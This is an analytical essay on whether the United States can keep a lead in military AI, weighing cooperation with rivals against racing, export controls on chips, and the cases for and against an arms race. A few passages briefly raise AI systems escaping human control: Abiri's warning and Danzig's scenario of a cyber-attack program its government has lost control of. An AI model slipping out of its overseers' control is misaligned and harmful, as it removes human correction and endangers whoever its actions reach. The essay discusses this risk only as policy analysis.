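# Can the United States Out-Innovate Its Rivals in Military AI? Leaking Technology and the Case for Cooperation over Racing

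## The question and its terms

Since the early Cold War, American defence planners have relied on having better weapons than their rivals because they could not count on having more. Artificial intelligence puts that approach in doubt. If a rival can match an American advance in AI within months, what does the United States achieve by making it first?

In a hypothetical case, an American company trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the US military uses it to look for weak points in Chinese military networks. Seven months later, a Chinese company has a model about as good. How much the United States has gained depends on whether it repaired its own networks in those seven months and whether it found weak points that China could not then close. It also depends on who else gets the second model. If the Chinese company posts it for anyone to download, criminal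 gangs and small hostile states have it too, and both governments may end up less safe than before either model existed.

### From nuclear weapons to learning machines

The Pentagon calls its approach "offset". In the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript of 2015, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, explained that the United States looks for an advantage that makes a great power's numbers matter less, rather than trying to match it tank for tank or ship for ship. In the 1950s that advantage was battlefield nuclear weapons, intended to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. After the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity in the 1970s, it was precision-guided conventional weapons, which American forces used in the Gulf War of 1991. The third offset, which the Pentagon announced in 2014, relies on AI and autonomy: machines that respond to cyber or missile attacks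 faster than people can, software that helps commanders decide, and uncrewed vehicles that fight alongside crewed ones.

Even Work, the third offset's chief advocate, did not think it would give the United States an enduring 40-year advantage, and he assumed that other countries would copy it quickly. He thought the United States was in good shape as long as these "fast followers" were chasing it, saying, "Everybody thinks about fast, I think about followers." That is a reasonable answer if the leader keeps producing new advances about as quickly as others copy the old ones, and if the copies do no great harm in the meantime, but both conditions are disputed for AI.

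One reason is where the technology comes from. In the decades of the first two offsets, the American government paid for a large part of the world's research and could keep much of it secret. Sargent and Gallo (2021) measured the change since then in *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. American defence research alone made up 36 percent of the world's spending on research and development in 1960, but only 3.1 percent in 2019. Within the United States, the federal share fell from 65 to 21 percent over the same years, while the share paid by business rose from 33 to 71 percent. The federal research budget more than doubled after inflation, but business spending grew to more than fifteen times its 1960 level. The Pentagon also remains a major funder in some fields, and is still the dominant funder of engineering research, according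 to an infographic in War on the Rocks.

Private firms develop the most capable AI models for programmers, office workers and consumers, and armed forces then adapt them. This makes AI a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses, so commercial progress also adds to military capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) contrasts AI with earlier military technologies, most of which militaries developed themselves, and adds that AI depends on a global supply chain. A company has to show its product to customers, and rivals can study whatever it sells. Firms sometimes hold a model back, but they earn nothing from customers who cannot use it, whereas a government that has classified a bomb design is under no commercial pressure to release it.

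### What military AI covers

Weapons make up a minority of military AI. Much of the rest is software that sorts information or helps staff officers plan, and the same model may do both.

The best-known American targeting system is the Maven Smart System, command software that combines imagery and other sensor data and helps staff pick out possible targets. The trade publication MeriTalk lists it among the systems that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would fund. The largest numbers are for drones. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions. Many of these would be one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit the target. Human pilots steer many drones by remote control, so not every drone counts as AI, but the Pentagon budgets for drones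 and AI together.

The clearest current examples in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and logistics are projects still under way. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, requests $500 million for a group of AI projects in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). They include software to draft intelligence reports, to automate work in support of cyber operations, and to manage maintenance and supply. Planning software is further along. Adam Lackey, whose company Onebrief sells an AI-enabled planning tool, writes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) that the tool is in use at several of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region of the world.

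### Lead, lag and spread

A *lead* is the distance between the most advanced actor and a rival. One can give it as a ratio of capability or as a length of time, and the two can come apart. The *lag* is the lead in months: the time a follower takes to match what the leader could already do. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that one could measure capability on a single scale and that it doubled at a steady pace. Then

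ratio of capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If capability doubles every six months, a leader who is six months ahead is twice as capable as the follower. If progress speeds up and capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lead makes the leader four times as capable. So a rival can stay six months behind for years while the capability gap widens, and the lead in months alone isn't enough to determine the size of that gap.

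*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to others by any route, whether publication, purchase, imitation, theft or independent discovery. *Proliferation* is a narrower term for the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states or to non-state groups. It is diffusion when the Chinese army builds a supply-planning tool as good as the American one, and proliferation when a terrorist group obtains a model that can help it make a pathogen. The harm to the victims would be much the same whichever country's laboratory the model came from. A large American lead over China would not prevent this kind of proliferation if an American company released the model.

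A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond, leaving both less safe even if neither wants a conflict. Meserole traced the problem to uncertainty. With a new weapon, states can be unsure how it will be used or how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how armies would use them until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each worried that the other's missiles would turn out more powerful than its own. AI brings both kinds of uncertainty at once, and a cautious military planner will prepare for the worse possibilities.

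A state that makes its rival less secure may deter an attack, but harm follows if the rival's response cancels the gain or if both sides end up with a worse kind of war. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this point in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), drawing on the political scientist Charles Glaser. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany pursued it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered from a weapon that gave neither side much advantage.

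### Whether this is an arms race

People often call the competition in military AI an *arms race*, a competitive build-up in which each rival arms faster than normal in response to the other. Testing whether one is under way requires defining "normal". Scharre used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time. The countries must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies, and their rivalry, not domestic causes, must drive the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25.

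Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private firms spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. The spending argument was strong at the time, because even doubling the Pentagon's AI research would have raised the whole defence budget by only about 0.7 percent, far below Wallace's threshold. Scharre also objected to the term itself, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

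In fiscal 2026 the Pentagon gave AI and autonomy their own budget line for the first time and requested $13.4 billion, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The request for fiscal 2027 was $102.5 billion.

| Fiscal year | What the figure counts | Amount | Share of defence budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development (estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% | Scharre |
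| 2026 request | AI and autonomy, mostly drones | $13.4 billion | 1.3% | CDO Magazine |
| 2027 request | AI, drones, counter-drone defences, related logistics | $102.5 billion | 7.1% | Department of War |
| 2027 request | The AI lines alone | $48.9 billion | 3.4% | Department of War |

The rows count different things. Bloomberg counted only research, whereas more than half of the 2027 total is for the drone programme, including $14.4 billion for defence against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Nearly all of the money for AI proper, $46 billion, would go to computing infrastructure, which MeriTalk describes as a multi-year effort. Some spending on AI software is never labelled as AI because, as Lackey explains, commands mostly buy it from the same operating accounts that pay for training and maintenance.

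Subject to those cautions, Scharre's calculation no longer gives the same answer. The increase in requested funding for AI and autonomy from 2026 to 2027 would alone add more than 8 percent to the whole defence budget before inflation, which is close to Wallace's threshold even if no other programme grows.

Congress seems unlikely to fund it in that form. The administration put the entire $102.5 billion into a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November 2026 that a package of that size was "not going to happen". The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and was to receive up to $54.6 billion,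 according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own bill, *Defense, 2027*, gives the group an additional $3 billion, part of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems.

Spending on autonomy could rise anyway at the expense of other weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, raised that possibility in June, according to *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026). This would change what the armed forces buy without the growth in total spending that Wallace's definition requires.

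The evidence from total spending is mixed. The full request would raise American defence spending by $445 billion, or 42 percent. *Trump's Budget Would Prioritize War Over Families*, by Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democratic critic of the request, calls this the biggest one-year increase since the Korean War. Without the $350 billion package, the rise would be about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation, which is fast but below the threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the committee's recommended sum as the largest annual discretionary defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation, yet puts it at only 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average.

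Wallace's definition also requires a second country and the right motive, and the evidence for both is thin. China publishes no figure for military AI spending to compare with the American one. Part of the American increase has causes other than China: the Pentagon justifies its drone programme by citing lessons from recent wars, and operations in 2026 showed that American munitions stocks were low. The "arms race" label therefore remains unproven, but the size of the budget alone no longer rules it out, as it did for Scharre in 2021. Scharre still saw a danger, which he thought "security dilemma" described better.

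### Three positions

In 2018, Meserole saw three options for Washington and Beijing: full cooperation, full competition, and a mix of selective export controls and channels for sharing information. Meserole preferred the mix as the least bad. The debate has since settled into three positions.

Advocates of cooperation argue that AI technology leaks to rivals too fast for a lead to be worth much, and that only an agreement with those rivals can contain the most dangerous capabilities. Advocates of staying ahead think the United States can keep inventing faster while denying its rivals advanced chips and other inputs, and many of them doubt that anyone could check whether China was keeping an agreement. Others care less about who invents a capability than about who fields it, and expect the advantage to go to whichever armed forces first have trained units using AI regularly.

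## The case for cooperation

The argument for cooperation is older than AI. On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb at the University of Chicago warned their government in *The Franck Report* not to rely on its head start (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They considered how the United States might protect itself without an international agreement, and thought almost all of the options would fail.

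The Franck Report argued that secrecy would fail because the basic physics was common knowledge. Soviet scientists had understood its implications by 1940, and in peacetime the American project's own staff would scatter to universities and carry on with related work. It would be "foolish to hope" that secrecy could "protect us for more than a few years". The United States could not count on cornering the uranium supply either. Friendly countries controlled the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and very probably had uranium too. American industry could make more and better bombs than any other country's, but a larger stock would not prevent a surprise attack, and a rival who feared falling far behind might be tempted to strike first. By the report's rough estimate, other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start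 and eight to ten to draw level.

The Franck Report called for an agreement to prevent nuclear war, enforced by inspectors so that no government would have to stake its existence on another's signature. Every great power had cities to lose, so the report argued that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way. Resident inspectors would ration uranium ore at the mines, or an international agency would keep account of every pound. Without such an agreement, the only protection the report could offer was to disperse American cities and industry until no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking.

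They were right that rivals would copy the bomb. The American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites that precedent against hopes of a lasting lead in AI. But the nuclear arms race has not so far led to the war they expected, even though the great powers never accepted the controls they proposed. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that neither side could attack without expecting ruin in return. Someone who favours racing can therefore accept that rivals will catch up and still think the United States safe enough.

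### The argument applied to AI

Several writers have since rebuilt the argument for AI. None of them states all of it in this form, but between them they hold that:

1. Rivals copy advances in AI soon after they appear.
2. The leader's advances speed the followers up.
3. Copies reach actors whose safety standards are weaker than the leader's.
4. No state can stop this spread by acting alone.
5. Therefore, containing the danger requires agreement with rivals.

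Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy under President Clinton, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that technological superiority does not amount to security. He accepted that the American military has strong reasons to seek better technology than any possible enemy. But armed forces are adopting systems that are new, complex and hard to understand, and that interact with one another, so some of them will go wrong. Deterrence, he wrote, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", so the threat of retaliation cannot prevent these malfunctions.

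He thinks copying makes this worse because it almost always follows soon after invention and puts destructive systems in the hands of people who care less about safety or spend less on it. The leader's progress therefore increases the number of places where an accident can start. If a pathogen or computer virus escapes from a rival's laboratory, Americans may suffer as much as the rival does.

Danzig concluded that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their own systems. He called for agreed ways of reporting accidents, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. An accident-reporting system is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The need for one is clearest in cyber operations. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, Danzig imagined an AI system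 attacking another country's networks when nobody in that country can tell whether the attack is deliberate, a malfunction or the equivalent of a laboratory leak. If a government has lost control of the program, both it and its rival have good reason to want the accident reported.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson object to the idea of a race itself. They point out that military AI has no clear end like the space race's flag on the Moon. When one side moves ahead, the other follows, and both go on building. The leader could win in a lasting sense only by using a temporary advantage to cripple its rival for good, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation unless it submits. Arbel and Tokson suspect that politicians who speak of winning have not thought this through,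 and say that anyone who does mean this should tell the public.

They also argue that when the leader speeds up, its rivals do too. Knowledge escapes through published research, researchers who change jobs, espionage, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A new product can also help competitors by showing that an approach works. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but rivals now knew that the approach paid off, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later. Franck and colleagues had the same worry about the atomic bomb in 1945. Until one exploded, other countries would have to guess whether it could be built.

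Arbel and Tokson make broader and less specific proposals than those on Danzig's list. They mention cooperation on safety standards, a measured pace for the most advanced development, and international agreements on military AI, but they do not work out the terms of any of these.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Peking University law scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) assesses the case for racing on its own terms. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that governments should put off safety rules until they have won the race. Putting them off is a good bargain only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and getting there first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

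Abiri rejects all three. The lead does not last, because the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank sharply within about a year. Well-designed rules often help an industry, although Abiri admits that bad ones do real damage and cites the cost of American banking reform to small banks. Much of the evidence on this point comes from other industries, which makes it weaker support for a claim about AI. On security, Abiri argues that racing without rules worsens disinformation and cyberattacks now, and that within a few years it will spread models that lower the expertise needed to make biological weapons. Once a developer posts such a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. Later, AI that matches or exceeds human abilities might escape human control. Abiri treats this as the most fundamental objection to racing, because developers would get no second chance.

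Abiri proposes starting with domestic testing and oversight of powerful models, then working with other governments on shared norms against using AI for biological weapons, channels for reporting incidents, and tighter controls on the transfer of dangerous tools. Abiri calls the article diagnostic and argues against a policy without designing the agreement that would replace it.

### Speed and the size of the gap

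A leader can speed up its followers without losing ground to them. Suppose a dangerous capability lies four doublings beyond what the leader can do today, and the follower copies everything after six months. If the leader's capability doubles every six months, the leader reaches the dangerous level in 24 months and the follower in 30. If it doubles every three months instead and the follower's delay stays the same, the leader gets there in 12 months and the follower in 18.

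The follower has the dangerous capability a year sooner than before, yet the ratio of capability has doubled from two to four, as in the earlier example. The ratio would fall back to two only if the follower's delay also shrank to three months.

So acceleration can improve America's position relative to China while making both countries less safe. Much of the disagreement over racing arises because people who fear losing a war care mainly about relative position, while people who fear engineered pandemics or runaway systems care about how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. Arbel and Tokson sometimes also suggest that speed may not widen the gap at all. That would require rivals to catch up more quickly as the leader accelerates, which the o1 case makes plausible but does not establish in general.

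Some technologies hardly leak. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. They explain that building these aircraft and lithography machines takes factories, enormous investment and know-how that workers learn on the job, while an advance in AI can spread through a paper, a publicly accessible model or a single new employee.

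This is a good answer for ideas but a poor one for hardware. Advanced AI models run on chips made with the lithography that Arbel and Tokson describe as hard to copy. They acknowledge that a sustainable lead may come from chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity. They reply that o1 shifted the competition from computing power towards better methods, where Chinese firms could innovate for themselves. But a firm that knows the method still needs chips to run it for millions of users or for an army. The first premise is therefore much safer as a claim about knowledge than about everything a country needs to use AI on a large scale.

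Arbel and Tokson also consider recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The first country to achieve it might see its lead compound. They doubt that this would last, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would limit progress, and China builds power stations quickly. Their appeal to scaling laws is weak evidence, because those laws relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, not to how fast an automated researcher could find better training methods. If hardware or electricity is the limit, the country with more of it benefits. At present, the United States has the advantage in chips and China has it in electricity.

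### What a leader can do before the copy arrives

The premises concern how long a lead lasts, not what the leader can do with it while it lasts. Danzig, who warned in 2018 that superiority was not security, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the first mover in AI and cyber operations has an advantage that is "significant but perishable". The first country with a good model for finding software flaws can repair its own software before anyone attacks it. It can also deter an opponent by planting means of attack in the opponent's systems.

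These two positions are compatible, because a head start can be valuable and still do nothing to prevent accidents. But Danzig's example suggests that a lead can be worth having even if the technology leaks, because some gains outlast the lead that produced them. A repaired flaw stays repaired after the rival has the same model. Abiri's description of racing as an exchange of "permanent risks for temporary benefits" is therefore too simple.

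A short lead could also be enormously valuable. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work) might suddenly give one side a decisive "wonder weapon". His example was a model equal to a million of the best programmers. Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, did not predict this but said governments should prepare for it. If he is right that there is even a small chance of this, it is much harder to argue that a lead of months is hardly worth pursuing.

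Critics of racing have answers, but they concede more than their titles suggest. Arbel and Tokson say that an American lead in AI is "worth having". They object that governments treat this lead as overriding when they should weigh it against its drawbacks, as they would a lead in any other industry. They add that even very advanced AI might not neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, since many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks. They also argue that a state that feared such a weapon might strike before the weapon was ready.

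Abiri goes further and allows that giving up oversight might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. Abiri does not think it would, arguing that the rival gets the same capability months later and that the leader has meanwhile deployed systems without safeguards. That may well be right for some capabilities, but the argument depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth, which neither article estimates.

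Franck and colleagues saw no conflict between valuing a lead and wanting an agreement. If effective control looked unlikely, they advised, the government should avoid even an early demonstration of the bomb, to delay the arms race and increase the American head start. A longer lead would strengthen the country's position in the race "or in any later attempt at international agreement". Present-day advocates of cooperation rarely point out that a country can use its time ahead to negotiate from strength, perhaps because the point is uncomfortable for them.

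### Restraint without agreement

A country can race less without agreeing limits with a rival, and several of the arguments above support only racing less. If safety rules barely slow development, as Abiri maintains, the United States has reason to adopt them whatever Beijing does. Abiri sets aside whether cooperation would be preferable and focuses on whether deregulation delivers the promised security. Much of Danzig's advice, such as planning for accidents and designing systems to fail without disaster, is also for one country acting alone.

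A government can do all this and keep competing. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy. Someone who accepts Jackson's view could agree with nearly every criticism of reckless racing and still see no need for a treaty.

One state can also stop some of the spread by itself, because some of it is voluntary. Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Abiri lists Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, among those that "leaked", but Meta released it deliberately. The model that leaked, in March 2023, was the original Llama. The American government could in principle forbid such deliberate releases by its own companies without anyone else's consent.

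The United States cannot forbid Chinese companies to release their models. In Chen and LaMattina's *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*, for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center objects to American restrictions and argues that bad actors will still find capable models while China's open ones keep improving. The claim that no state can stop the spread alone is therefore sound only for capabilities that a rival has also reached or soon will, which depends on how fast rivals copy.

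A larger difficulty is that the fourth premise leads to the conclusion only if no country can defend itself well enough against the technology that spreads. Franck and colleagues saw this, but the only defence they could find was to break up America's great cities, which was so drastic that it strengthened their case for agreement.

Some dangers from AI are harder to defend against than others. Repairing software is expensive but familiar work, and better models help with it. A new pathogen is harder to defend against, and in that way closer to the atomic bomb, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than sending out a software update. Accidents inside a rival's armed forces are harder still, since Washington can do nothing on its own to make Chinese military systems reliable. The argument for cooperation is therefore strongest for pathogens and military accidents,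 and fairly weak for ordinary cyberattacks.

### Whether rivals would agree

Rapid copying does not show that the United States could get an agreement, even where one would help. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that China would keep one, and argues that Beijing has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing them. Trade is an imperfect guide, because a government that evades a trade rule may gain by it for years, while evading a limit on dangerous AI also exposes it to the danger. But the record gives American negotiators a reason to ask for proof of compliance, as Franck and colleagues did.

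Such proof is harder to get for AI than it seemed to be for uranium, because trained models, unlike ore, can be copied.

Abiri, like Arbel and Tokson, replies that treating AI as a race is part of what prevents agreement. On Abiri's account, Washington rejects strict international caps because it expects authoritarian rivals to ignore them, and Beijing opposes any framework that might contain its progress. The result is documents like the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments stressed the risks of advanced AI and, Abiri says, bound themselves only to meet again. Arbel and Tokson think agreements become conceivable again once governments stop asking who will win. But race thinking explains only some of the reluctance, because a government with no interest in winning could still fear that its rival would cheat.

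Agreement also requires the side that is ahead to give something up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, openly predicted that control would speed up the loss of the American monopoly, because the United States would have to share knowledge and eventually some installations with an international agency. It accepted this loss because it expected the monopoly to disappear anyway. The same reasoning applies to AI, and here fast copying does help the case for cooperation, because the leader gives up less by bargaining away a lead that would soon vanish.

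Fast copying might also reduce the reward for cheating, since a country that secretly broke an agreement would keep its advantage only until the others caught up. This applies much less to a military system that nobody outside the programme has seen than to products sold openly, which competitors can study. The incentive to cheat also depends on what the parties promise. Danzig's accident reports require little of either side, and a government gains little by failing to use them. But a government that secretly breaks a limit on the pace of development may gain the lead that the limit was meant to prevent.

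## The case for staying ahead

People who want the United States to stay ahead can accept that ideas leak. They base their case on the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, which Arbel and Tokson concede are hard to copy. A handful of firms produce this hardware, nearly all of them in the United States or friendly countries.

### Competition over inputs

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, the source of the National Institute for Public Policy's doubts about Chinese compliance. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They point out that arms control treaties cap the number of weapons, but inspectors have nothing similar to count in AI, since a lawyer and a hacker can use the same model. In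 their view, the two countries are really competing over the means of producing AI: computing power ("compute"), chip factories, skilled people and electricity. The West controls several of these, and they expect its control to last five to ten years, closer to ten if governments enforce it properly.

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants international limits because it trails in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so a limit on everyone would mainly slow the leading country. They also expect China to cheat, and they fear that an agreement would itself spread the technology. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, countries received nuclear technology and training for peaceful purposes, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg therefore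 want Washington to deny China and its partners chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled staff, while developing its own AI as fast as it can.

A country that is behind does have a reason to want limits, but as the Acheson-Lilienthal planners saw, that doesn't mean the leader would lose much by them. The argument therefore depends on how long the chokepoints last, and the paper is weak on this point. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing the five-to-ten-year figure. They call the figure a "half-life" without explaining what halves. Their footnote cites four works from 2022 to 2024, one of them a RAND report on preventing the theft of AI models. If the five years began in 2022, they would end in 2027. The figure is better read as a plausible guess than as a finding. Hochberg had already made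 the wider argument in 2024, so it did not originate with Claude.

### Chokepoints in American policy

A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that they can withhold it from a rival. Withholding it hurts the rival only if the rival cannot do without it, cannot soon make it, and cannot find a substitute. The suppliers must also all keep withholding it.

Advanced chips come closest to meeting these conditions, because making them takes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Controls at different stages of production support one another. A ban on selling chips gives China a reason to make its own, a ban on selling the machines makes that harder, and a ban on selling parts for the machines makes it harder for China to build them itself. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes that last step, noting that the United States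 and its allies restrict the major chipmaking systems but not many of their components.

Other inputs on Dodge and Hochberg's list are poor chokepoints. China is ahead in electricity and has plenty of talent. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, turned down a job at Apple and returned to China to found the AI company Moonshot. DeepSeek's founder reportedly sought out researchers trained in China. The chokepoint argument therefore applies mostly to chips and the equipment for making them.

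The policy Dodge and Hochberg call unilateral can't be entirely so, because a Dutch firm makes the machines and a Taiwanese firm makes the chips. In the Action Plan, the White House asks allies not to "backfill", meaning not to sell China what American firms are barred from selling it. If they do, it proposes using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. Denial therefore also depends on an agreement between governments, though Washington has far more ways to enforce an agreement with The Hague than with Beijing.

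### The official case

The official strategy focuses more on building than on denial. Most of the Action Plan concerns lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and exports of American chips and models to friendly countries. The White House argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race. Its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes the American lead to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to over-regulate it.

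Three days later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". That goes further than Robert Work's aim in 2015, which was only to stay ahead of fast followers. The Action Plan is closer to Work's aim, because in it the administration also prepares for rivals to catch up. Its discussion of testing describes the dangers in American models as "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future".

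The plan also encourages American firms to release open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Giving away models can make sense even while the United States withholds chips from China. If chips are the main limit on China, a free American model does the United States little harm and may win users who would otherwise build on a Chinese one.

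In 2026 the administration began to guard the models too. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House issued a memo in April on Chinese distillation of American models, a day after a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions for it. In NSPM-11, Trump gave agencies 120 days to set up partnerships with companies against such distillation. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled goods, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew them for all users, as Dodge and Hochberg recount in the journal version of their paper. The episode showed that a company may have to cut off its American users along with its foreign ones if it can't reliably tell them apart.

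### What AI companies argue

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case of any company for staying ahead, and it contrasts two futures. In one, Washington tightens chip controls, curbs distillation and promotes American AI at home and abroad, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap data centres and models to much of the world.

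Anthropic gives two main reasons for wanting the first future. Repression has always needed many willing police and informers, and powerful AI could do much of their work. A close race would also harm safety, because companies would release models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. Abiri blames the neglect of safety on racing, while Anthropic blames it on a narrow lead. Both could be right, since a country may neglect safety while trying to widen its lead.

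Advocates of staying ahead rarely mention that denial can widen the American lead without bringing a dangerous capability closer, as acceleration did for both countries in the earlier example. If the leader keeps its original pace and chip controls stretch the follower's delay from six months to 18, the leader still arrives in month 24, but the follower arrives in month 42 instead of month 30. The capability stays in fewer hands for longer, so someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics has reason to favor denial, provided that no American company releases the dangerous model openly. Dodge and Hochberg give up part of this benefit by also wanting maximum speed.

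How large a lead could chips provide? Anthropic cites projections that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. One can turn the earlier formula round to see what such a ratio might mean in time:

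lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio).

If capability depends only on compute, and compute doubles every six months in both countries, a follower with one eleventh of the leader's compute is about 21 months behind. But if copied methods let the follower get three times as much out of each chip, the leader's effective advantage falls to less than fourfold and the lag to about 11 months. These assumptions are crude, and a country never puts all of its chips into one model, but Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is at least the right order of magnitude for the gap it describes.

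In May 2026, though, Anthropic said the actual lead was "at least several months". It attributes the shortfall to smuggled chips, computing rented in other countries and distillation. If that is right, the lead should grow as Washington closes these routes. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips in November, so this explanation will soon be tested.

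The two futures are a poor guide to what is likely to happen. Anthropic compares tight controls that work with loose controls that fail, and leaves out a future in which Washington tightens the controls and China catches up regardless. It also has a commercial interest, because cheap Chinese models compete with its own. Other companies have different interests and favour different restrictions. Nvidia, for example, earns more when it can sell to more customers. OpenAI complained to a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, as Defense One (2026) reported. But OpenAI later signed a letter with Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other firms against a ban on open-weight models. CEPA reports that the signatories did not want policymakers to confuse distillation with theft.

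### Why weapons are hard to copy

Scholars of rising powers have often assumed that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy the results of research the leader paid for. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this is no longer true of advanced weapons. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighter jets, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage.

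Gilli and Gilli attribute this to complexity. A modern fighter has a vast number of interacting parts, and nearly all of them must work nearly all the time. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they observe that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for the F-35, which has only one engine. China lagged in both engines and aerospace software. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), they wrote that stolen files help a little, but engineers still need long and expensive trial and error.

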